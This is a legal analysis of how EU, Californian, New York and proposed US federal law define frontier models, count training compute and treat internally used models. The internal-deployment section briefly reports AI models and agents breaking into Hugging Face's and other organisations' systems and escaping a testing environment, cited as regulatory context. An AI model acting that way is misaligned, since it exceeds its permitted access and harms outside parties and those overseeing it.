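A company can train a model above the threshold and let only its own staff use it. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. If a company intends to release a model in the EU, it must notify the Commission before training and manage the model's risks throughout development. It is less clear whether these duties apply if the company never intends to supply the model to anyone else.

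The Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means supplying it for distribution or use there as part of a commercial activity. For AI systems, which combine a model with other components such as a user interface, the Act also applies when a company puts a system into service for its own use in the EU. Apollo Research points out that the provision on models does not mention putting them into service, which could support an argument that in-house models are outside the Act.

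Recital 97 weakens that argument. It treats a model as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An engineer in Dublin who uses an in-house model through a chat window is using such a system. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

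In the European Commission's view, a company that uses a model internally places it on the market "at least" when the company needs that use to offer a product or service to others in the EU, or when the use affects the rights of people there. The words "at least" mean that other internal uses may also count.

The Act also has two exceptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system enters service. Pistillo argues that these exceptions still allow the Act to cover other internal uses. On this reading, a company could experiment with a new model outside the Act, but the Act would apply once the company used the model for anything beyond scientific research, such as helping its legal department.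 Pistillo nevertheless calls the coverage of internal use an open question. California's SB 53 is more explicit and requires large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

The question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an analysis on the legal website Lawfare, Andrš (2026) warns that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act because they keep it in-house. Under the Commission's test, the answer could depend on whether OpenAI used the model for work essential to its products, and whether the break-in affected the rights of people in the EU.

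By October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Even if Article 2(8) excludes the test itself, regulators still have to decide whether it excludes harm outside the test.

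The Commission treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model, so an unreleased version of a product already on sale in the EU belongs to a model on the market. An unreleased model with its own pre-training run is harder to classify. For example, a company might train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keep it in-house, and use it only as a teacher for a smaller model that it sells in the EU. The teacher is arguably essential for providing that product, which would bring it under the Act, but the Commission's published examples do not include this case.

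## What the European Commission told developers to count, 2025

The AI Act sets a threshold for cumulative training compute without explaining in detail how to add it up. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on what to count. The Commission published them on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties for general-purpose models took effect. No authority in the EU, the US federal government or California has published more detailed counting rules.

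The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines do not bind the courts but that the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider that objects to a counting rule could therefore ignore it and defend its own reading of the law in court, but would risk a fine if it lost.

The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines, but no revised version is known as of December 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives publication dates in April and July 2026, probably by mistake, since it describes the 2025 test. The Digital Omnibus changes it lists do not affect how developers count compute.

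### Two counts for two thresholds

The guidelines use "training compute" for two different totals. A developer counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating a model's parameters when determining whether the model is general-purpose. The test for whether it exceeds 10^25 operations uses the cumulative total, which also includes work such as generating synthetic data.

The European Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act doesn't set this threshold. Recital 98 mentions models with at least a billion parameters, so the Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size and found totals from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. A model with 3.8 billion parameters fell below 10^23, while one with 600 million exceeded it because its developer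 trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission proposed a figure of 10^22 during the spring 2025 consultation. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its smaller reference models, which academics and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative. The test also allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 operations to train.

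The two counts can put a small model on different sides of the 10^23 general-purpose threshold. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^22 operations to generate private synthetic data and 8 × 10^22 to train a model on it. The narrower count is 8 × 10^22, below the threshold, but the cumulative total is 1.3 × 10^23. In a later FAQ on the Act, the European Commission describes the threshold as one of "cumulative compute", which would put this model above it. The guidelines define the terms more carefully and are probably the better authority.

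### What the cumulative total includes

Under Recital 111, cumulative training compute includes compute used for activities and methods intended to enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission made this a general rule in its guidelines, which tell providers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It chose a principle over a complete list because training methods change quickly. Compute used for a new technique therefore counts if the technique improves the model, even if the guidelines do not mention it.

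Any operation that directly contributes to a parameter update counts, whatever its purpose. This includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Erben and colleagues had advised against exempting safety training, because developers often cannot separate it from training that adds capabilities.

Providers must count the forward passes used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including any data they discarded. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because it needed all of them to find those 10. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, where a model produces many attempts and learns from their scores, although the guidelines do not discuss it by name.

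This rule can affect the compute count more than the training itself does. For example, training a student model with 40 billion parameters from scratch on 10 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^24 operations. A teacher model with 400 billion parameters, which took 7.2 × 10^25 operations to train, generates 4 trillion of those tokens, using about 8 × 10^11 operations per token.

| How the developer obtained the 4 trillion synthetic tokens | Operations for generation | Student's cumulative total |
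|---|---|---|
| Generated 12 trillion, kept a third, data private | 9.6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Generated 4 trillion, kept all, data private | 3.2 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^24 |
| Either method, data publicly accessible | Not counted | 2.4 × 10^24 |

The student exceeds the 10^25 threshold only if its developer discards most of the output and keeps the data private. A developer could lower its total by publishing the data, though this would give it to competitors. The guidelines do not specify when the data must become public, so a developer might try to publish it after training.

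A company that buys private synthetic data has to count the forward passes used to generate it, but may not know the size of the model used or how much output the seller discarded. The guidelines allow approximations but do not require the seller to supply the figures.

Providers must also count the compute used to produce any existing weights that they merge into a model or use as its starting point. If a company averages the weights of two models that were trained separately with 6 × 10^24 operations each, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25, even though the averaging itself takes almost no compute. If both models started from the same base model, it makes sense to count the base's compute only once, as Erben and colleagues recommend.

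### What providers can leave out

The European Commission lists six examples of compute that providers need not count. It gives reasons for only three of them and warns that the list may change as technology evolves.

| Compute that providers can leave out | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
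| Evaluations, red-teaming and other purely diagnostic work | It does not improve the model's capabilities |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | None given |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | None given |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | None given |

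The exemption for diagnostic work applies only if the work is "purely" diagnostic. If a red team uses a model to write attacks and the developer then trains on them, the attacks are synthetic data, and the compute used to generate them should count unless the data is public. A developer can leave out a failed experiment that its engineers used to choose a better learning rate, but not one whose weights it used in the final model.

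Excluding parent models probably affects totals the most. In the example above, the developer leaves out the 7.2 × 10^25 operations used to train the teacher. Including them would bring the first total to 8.4 × 10^25. The exclusion fits the wording of recital 111, which mentions generating synthetic data but not training the model that generates it. BIS's export rule, by contrast, sometimes counted the compute used to train a secret teacher.

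Erben and colleagues give a reason for leaving out the teacher model's training compute. They argue that nobody could reliably work out how much of it improved the data the teacher produced for the student, even with full access to the developer's records. Counting all of it could greatly overstate the teacher's contribution, especially if the developer also used the teacher for many other purposes. But if leaving it all out kept a very capable student below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission would have to designate the student or argue that it has high-impact capabilities.

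Auxiliary models help with training but are not part of the finished product. For example, a reward model scores answers, and a value function predicts how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. The exemption covers the compute used to train these models but does not mention the compute used to run them. The general rule therefore probably requires providers to count the operations a reward model performs when it scores training attempts.

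Activations are the intermediate results of a forward pass, which the computer needs again during the backward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers sometimes delete them and recalculate them when needed. Recalculating all of them in effect adds another forward pass, which raises the count from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token. The architecture method automatically excludes these repeated operations, but a provider that counts from its hardware may have to subtract them.

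### Training after release

A provider's total carries over when it releases a new version of a model. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities, and it treats any later development by the same provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. A company that uses 8 × 10^24 operations before release and another 3 × 10^24 to improve the model a year later therefore has a total of 1.1 × 10^25, and the presumption applies even if the company sells the improved version under a new name.

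According to the European Commission's FAQ, providers constantly make small changes to their models and sometimes market a version with more training as a new model. The Commission found no good way to decide which changes are large enough to create a new model, so it adopted this broad rule for now. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a release is legally a new model, because that can depend on unpublished details of its training.

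This approach is hard to reconcile with the words "prior to deployment" in recital 111. Read strictly, they limit the total to work done before release, so the company in the example would stay at 8 × 10^24. The Commission could answer that the improved version has its own deployment, and that the extra training came before that deployment. But it would then be treating the versions as separate for deployment and as one model for counting.

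Article 51(2) gives the Commission a better argument because it refers to the cumulative compute used to train a model and sets no time limit. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and recital 111 only lists what the total "includes". If later training did not count, a provider could stay under the threshold by releasing a weak model early and doing most of the training afterwards. The Court of Justice has not settled the question.

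The guidelines also do not say how to total compute under the lifecycle rule when a model has parallel versions. Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, then uses 3 × 10^24 to make a version for programming and another 3 × 10^24 to make a version for medicine. Each version has received 9 × 10^24 operations. If both are legally the same model, their combined total is 1.2 × 10^25, even though the medical version gains nothing from the programming version's training.

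Treating versions as one model can also delay a provider's duties. According to the FAQ, the extra time for models already on the market in August 2025 may also cover a version released later. A company could therefore release a much-improved version in late 2026 and still have until the 2027 deadline to comply, provided the new version came from the old pre-training run. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) says the Commission has only partly answered the question of what makes a model new.

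### When another company continues the training

A company that modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The AI Act doesn't contain this fraction, and its Recital 97 says only that companies may modify or fine-tune models into new ones.

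For the model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the one-third limit is 2.4 × 10^25 operations, enough to train all its parameters on another 10 trillion tokens. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example, running with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, would take about 35 days to perform that many operations. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications might meet the test in 2025 and described the test as mainly forward-looking.

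The limit is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. In the consultation, the Commission had proposed a fixed limit for systemic-risk models of one third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That is a seventh of the final limit in this example.

The fixed figure still applies as a fallback when a company does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it. The limit is then a third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for other general-purpose models. This fallback can be much stricter than the normal rule. If a model was trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, a company that knew this could use up to 10^24 to modify it, but a company that could not find out would reach its limit at about 3.3 × 10^22, a thirtieth as much.

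A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the top-tier duties.

The one-third rule can leave a model above 10^25 operations with no one responsible for notifying the Commission. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24. The modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the second company does not become its provider because it used less than a third of the original compute, and the first company did not carry out the extra training. This can happen whenever the original total is between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25. The Commission could still argue that the second company had significantly changed the model, because the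 one-third test is only indicative.

If the second company instead added 4 × 10^24 operations, it would exceed the one-third limit and become the provider. Under the rule on reused weights, it would also have to count the original 9 × 10^24, for a total of 1.3 × 10^25.

The guidelines do not say whether to add up several modifications by the same company. A company might use a quarter of the original compute in January and another quarter in June, staying below the limit each time but exceeding it overall. It can also be unclear who made a modification. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's online service, the provider usually keeps control of the weights. The Commission says this control may be an important factor in deciding which of them modified the model.

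### How accurate the total must be

Providers can use any estimation method, including the hardware and architecture methods, if they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. All operations count equally, whatever their floating-point precision.

If a provider reports 9.0 × 10^24 operations, the true total could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to about 1.2 × 10^25. The European Commission bases the duty to notify on the estimate, so this provider would have to notify only if its estimate later rose above the threshold.

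A provider that is free to choose its method could be tempted to report the lower result. Suppose the architecture method gives 8.5 × 10^24 and the hardware method gives 1.2 × 10^25, which is a typical difference. If the hardware figure is accurate, reporting the architecture figure would understate the compute by more than 30% of the reported amount. A provider that knew both figures would therefore need a good reason to trust the lower one.

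Providers must round the total to two significant figures, so they report 1.04 × 10^25 as 1.0 × 10^25 in the notification. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* tells providers to submit notifications through EU SEND, a confidential document-sharing platform.

### How the rules differ from the experts' proposal

The Commission drew on advice from the Joint Research Centre's pool of experts, including Erben and colleagues. Their framework counts compute by default and excludes it only if it meets clear criteria. All operations that directly contribute to parameter updates count. In doubtful cases, computation counts if it updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

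The second question is whether the material is useful for one particular model or could be reused by other developers. The experts compare reusable synthetic data to a standard data set, which a developer can use without counting the effort that went into making it. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, searched through possible moves to improve on its own predictions, then learned from the results. The experts would count the search as well as the learning, because the positions in its games reflected its ability at that moment and would have been much less useful for training another program.

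The Commission's rule also counts such games if they are private. If the developer published them, the rule, read literally, would exempt them as public synthetic data. The experts' test would still count them, because publication does not change how closely they depend on the program being trained.

Erben and colleagues also examine Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI. Its developers collected answers from several models, had another model grade them, and paired better answers with worse ones. They then trained Tülu to favour the better answers while comparing its predictions with those of a frozen earlier copy. The experts would count this training and the frozen copy's calculations, because both depend on the particular model. They would leave out generating and grading the answers, because other developers could reuse the graded answers. The Commission would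 count generating the answers unless they were public, and its general rule probably covers grading them too.

The final stage used only about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original training, but it raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues note that methods like this can significantly improve particular capabilities while barely changing the total, so even a perfect count would not reflect some changes that matter for risk.

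The table compares the main differences between the two approaches.

| Question | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Does generating private, reusable synthetic data count? | No | Yes |
| Does training an auxiliary model count? | Yes, if it and the main model train each other | No |
| How should a developer count existing models combined into a mixture of experts? | Use the largest model's compute | Include the compute behind all the weights |
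| Can a developer omit small items? | It need not track items that together use less than 20% of the total | There is no general exemption |
| Which estimate should it report? | The geometric mean of both standard methods | Any estimate it believes is within 30% |

The Commission had little room to follow the experts on synthetic data, because recital 111 names synthetic data generation. The experts acknowledged this, but worried about treating a company that generates data in-house differently from one that buys it. The Commission's rule avoids that difference in principle by counting private data in both cases. In practice, the company that generates the data has the records to count it, while the buyer may have to guess.

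The Commission's total differs most from Erben and colleagues' when a developer combines models. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that builds ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one mixture-of-experts model. They would start from a total of 10^25, because combining existing models does not necessarily create new capabilities. The Commission's rule on reused weights gives 10^26 if the ten models were trained independently. Erben and colleagues recognised that their approach could let developers hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and said regulators might have to add up the compute of all the models if this happened.

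The proposed 20% allowance would have saved developers some record-keeping, but it could also have kept some models below the 10^25 threshold. If a developer tracked 9 × 10^24 operations and left out another 2 × 10^24, the omitted operations would be about 18% of the full total of 1.1 × 10^25, which is within the allowance. Under the Commission's rules, the developer has to include those operations and notify the Commission.

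## California's 10^26 rule and other US law, 2024 to 2026

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, has a single sentence on what developers must count and no equivalent of the European Commission's annex. An earlier bill, SB 1047, had a more detailed definition that covered some of the points SB 53 leaves open.

### SB 1047's double test

SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a very large model and to assess its risks before using or releasing it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the bill's definitions as of June 2024. A "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and that compute had to cost more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated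 the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips would have used the same prices as one that rented them.

The dollar test addressed a weakness of fixed compute thresholds, which don't adjust as operations get cheaper each year. On Clark's March 2024 assumptions, 10^26 operations with 8-bit numbers cost $69 million, excluding failed attempts. At that price, a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to spend $100 million. If prices have halved since then, it would now need about 2.9 × 10^26. With 16-bit numbers, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million in 2024, so the compute test would have been harder to meet than the dollar test until prices fell.

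The committee used the $100 million figure to reassure start-ups. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, could have reset the compute threshold by regulation from 2027, but only the Legislature could have changed the dollar figure. As chips got cheaper, the fixed dollar figure would have steadily raised the effective compute threshold, even if models that cost less than $100 million became more dangerous.

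SB 1047 set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning. A company that used at least that much compute to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model. If it used less, the result was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable precautions against harm from it. Developers of open-weight models were therefore partly responsible for other companies' changes.

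SB 1047's limit was fixed, while the EU's is one-third of the original model's training compute. The two limits are almost the same for a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, for which the EU limit is 3.3 × 10^25.

SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped both the training-cost test and the separate threshold for fine-tuning. The statute contains no explanation for this, but the most likely reason is that SB 53 protects smaller companies with a revenue test instead. Revenue is easier to check than a developer's own estimate of what its compute would have cost at market prices.

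### What SB 53 counts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that only analyses proteins would therefore fall outside the law regardless of its training compute, and SB 53 has no equivalent of Executive Order 14110's 10^23 threshold for biological models.

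The total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Successive runs therefore count together, which BIS's 2024 proposal had left unclear. The developer in the earlier example, who used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, would have a frontier model.

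The word "any" also means that training counts no matter when it happens. SB 53 doesn't include the EU recital's phrase "prior to deployment", so a model could become a frontier model through training its developer adds a year after release.

Parallel versions of a model are probably simpler to count in California than in the EU. SB 53 refers to modifications of "a preceding foundation model", which suggests that each version's total includes only the original training run and the compute the developer used to produce that version. Under that reading, compute spent on a programming version would not count towards a medical version made from the same base. In the EU, the compute for both versions could be added together, because the Commission's rule treats them as legally one model.

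SB 53 doesn't define an operation, a training run or fine-tuning. It also sets no margin of error or estimation method, so a developer close to the threshold has to choose its own method and be ready to defend it.

### When a company becomes a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a person (including a company) who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the 10^26 specification.

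A company that starts a training run planned to reach 2 × 10^26 operations therefore becomes a frontier developer on the first day, months before the model passes the threshold. The company must at least have "initiated" the training, so a plan alone is not enough. The EU's duty to notify can begin earlier, when a provider knows that a planned run will pass 10^25.

The definition of a frontier model covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Because this is in the past tense, a company could argue that no frontier model exists during the training run, so nobody can yet be its developer. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the words "initiated" and "intends to use" with almost no purpose.

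The outcome is less clear if the company abandons the run. If it stops at 6 × 10^25 operations, it has no frontier model to report on. But because it started training with the required intent, it might still be a frontier developer under SB 53's whistleblower protections, which cover risks from foundation models in general.

### How the revenue test divides the duties

A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory owned by a large technology company counts its parent's revenue. An investor's revenue doesn't count if the investor doesn't control the laboratory.

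| Duty or penalty | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Assess catastrophic risks and summarise the results | No | Yes |
| Face SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

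SB 53 sets civil penalties only for large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents, but they face no civil penalty under the act if they fail to do so.

Because the test is based on revenue rather than spending, a start-up could raise several billion dollars, train one of the world's most capable models and still have only the lighter duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that this might require another law.

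### Synthetic data and distillation

SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. The argument for not counting the compute used to generate it is that the statute covers computing power used to train, and a model generating text is not being trained. The EU's recital does mention synthetic data generation.

SB 53 probably does not count compute used to generate training text before a run, because the items it says the total "shall include" are all forms of training or modification. That compute could still arguably count, since the list need not be complete and courts must interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. A developer that uses a large share of its compute to produce private training data has, in an ordinary sense, used that compute to build the model.

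Reinforcement learning is different because the statute names it. The compute used to produce the model's attempts most naturally counts as part of the "computing for" reinforcement learning.

The compute used to train a teacher model almost certainly doesn't count towards its student, because the student has its own original training run and the teacher is not a "preceding foundation model" that the developer modified. But if the developer starts from the teacher's weights, for example by removing some of its parameters and training the rest, the student is a modification of the teacher and the teacher's compute counts.

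### Fine-tuning another company's model

The counting rule includes the original training run but does not specify who must have carried it out. If a company downloads an open-weight frontier model and fine-tunes it for an afternoon, the rule, read literally, adds the original developer's compute to the company's own, so the fine-tuned version is also a frontier model.

The second company isn't necessarily a frontier developer, though, because that definition depends on the computing power that the *person* has used or intends to use, and this company used very little. The opposing argument is that the definition refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original run, so the whole total counts toward the second company.

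The narrower reading is stronger because it gives the reference to the person's own compute some effect and fits the Legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reaches a related conclusion about New York's law, which uses the same definitions. It states that companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers. Those cases are easy because the companies don't change the model's weights. A company that changes the weights has done some training, so it has to rely on the argument about its own compute.

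Under the narrower reading, a company could add 9 × 10^25 operations to another company's frontier model, almost enough to train a new one, and remain outside SB 53. SB 1047 would have covered the company at a third of that amount. The narrower reading could also leave a frontier model with no frontier developer, if one company stopped training just below 10^26 operations and another took the model over the threshold. The EU's one-third rule can create a similar gap.

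### What makes a modification material

SB 53 doesn't define "material" in its counting rule. The phrase "or other material modifications" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are material, so a developer should count them however small they are. The word therefore matters mainly for other techniques, such as merging two models or adding a component that processes images. A sensible test would be whether the change noticeably affects what the model can do, but a developer could also argue for a test based on the amount of compute.

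The statute uses a different phrase, "substantially modified", for changes that require a new public report. Large frontier developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has been substantially modified, but they don't have to explain what they treat as material when they count compute.

SB 53 doesn't expressly authorise any state agency to settle these questions by regulation. It provides for regulations only on incident reporting, where the Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. An agency could still publish its view of the counting rule, but a binding answer would have to come from the courts or the Legislature. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties.

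### The yearly review

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year. Its first report to the Legislature with recommendations is due by 1 January 2027. Unlike the European Commission or the agency proposed in SB 1047, the department cannot change the compute threshold itself.

The department has to consider several things:

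- Thresholds in international standards and federal law. It must align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes.
- The views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies.
- Whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will apply to them.
- Whether the definitions are simple to apply.
- Whether outsiders can check who is covered.

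A threshold based on training compute gives early notice but is hard for outsiders to verify, as the wide margins of error in Epoch AI's estimates show. One based on test results would be easier to verify but would give notice later. The department may therefore have to decide whether early notice or outside verification matters more.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a broader definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

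The first version, like SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made from a frontier model through "knowledge distillation" if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) describes knowledge distillation as supervised learning in which a larger model, or its output, helps train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The bill text on the New York State Senate's website based compute costs on average US cloud prices at the start of training, much as SB 1047 had.

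At Clark's 2024 prices, $5 million would buy about 7 × 10^24 operations with 8-bit numbers, so New York could have covered a distilled model below even the EU's 10^25 threshold. The test would have been difficult to apply, because someone would have had to decide whether the smaller model's capabilities were "similar or equivalent", and a company that trained on text copied from the internet might not have known how much of it came from a frontier model.

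New York's amendment removed the distillation rule and the $100 million test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also replaced a test of each company's compute spending with California's $500 million revenue test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* likewise reports that the final version matches California's law on which models it covers.

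The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats SB 53's counting rule almost word for word, so the same uncertainties about synthetic data, fine-tuning and material modifications apply in New York. The removal of the distillation rule helps with one of them, because it suggests that the shared wording does not cover distilled models. If it did, New York's legislators would not have needed a separate rule for them, and a court is unlikely to read that rule back into the act after legislators removed it. The removal is weaker evidence of what California's legislators meant.

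Some differences remain. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities' academic research. Large frontier developers must also submit to a new office in the Department of Financial Services a statement about their ownership and contacts. That office must report every year from 2028 and may recommend changes to the act, but it does not have to review the compute threshold specifically. The act also has a section on rulemaking, so New York may be able to clarify the counting rule by regulation.

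### Federal law in December 2026

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* on 2 December. Executive Order 14110 created a federal duty to report models above a compute threshold, and no general duty of this kind has replaced it since the order was revoked. Days before 4 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order establishing federal reviews of new frontier models, but Roll Call reporter Mollenkamp describes the reviews as voluntary.

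No federal statute preempts, or overrides, the states' frontier AI laws either. Trump signed an executive order in late 2025 that aimed to curb such laws, and DWT notes that the president's National Policy Framework for AI called for preempting state rules on AI development. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so an act of Congress could end California's rule.

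The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most detailed federal proposal with its own compute threshold. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released in June 2026. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) page lists the bill's referral to two House committees that day as the last action. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

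### How the FRONTIER Act would count

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's threshold and nearly the same counting rule. It counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "substantial modification", while California's term is "material modifications". The Commerce Department would have 180 days to issue criteria for what counts as substantial.

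The bill defines that term as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that calls for a new risk assessment. This definition is poorly suited to a rule for counting compute, because releasing weights takes no training compute and a long training run might not change how the developer deploys the model.

The definition of a frontier developer also omits California's reference to the compute a person "has used, or intends to use", and covers any entity that has trained, or started training, a frontier model with enough compute to meet the specification. A company that lightly fine-tunes another's frontier model would therefore lose its best argument against counting the original model's training compute toward its own total.

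The bill has two higher tiers of developers, based on figures for the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

These tests would classify a heavily funded start-up as large sooner than California's. A company that had spent $3 billion and earned $60 million over three years would count as large under the federal bill but not under SB 53. A company with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier under both, however much it spent.

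Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. Greater efficiency could make models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations dangerous, but only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them.

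The bill addresses distillation in its emergency powers instead of its definition. The Secretary of Commerce could order a suspension of the development or use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also apply to any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, regardless of the later model's compute total. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It would probably not bind an unrelated competitor that distilled the model on its own.

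### Supporters and opponents

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers over transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws it targets. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which is distinguished mainly by requiring third-party audits, shortly before the June draft appeared, according to *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The bill seems meant to displace existing state duties as well, since it targets laws that states had already passed, although the word "new" in Trahan's summary could suggest that those duties would survive.

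The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

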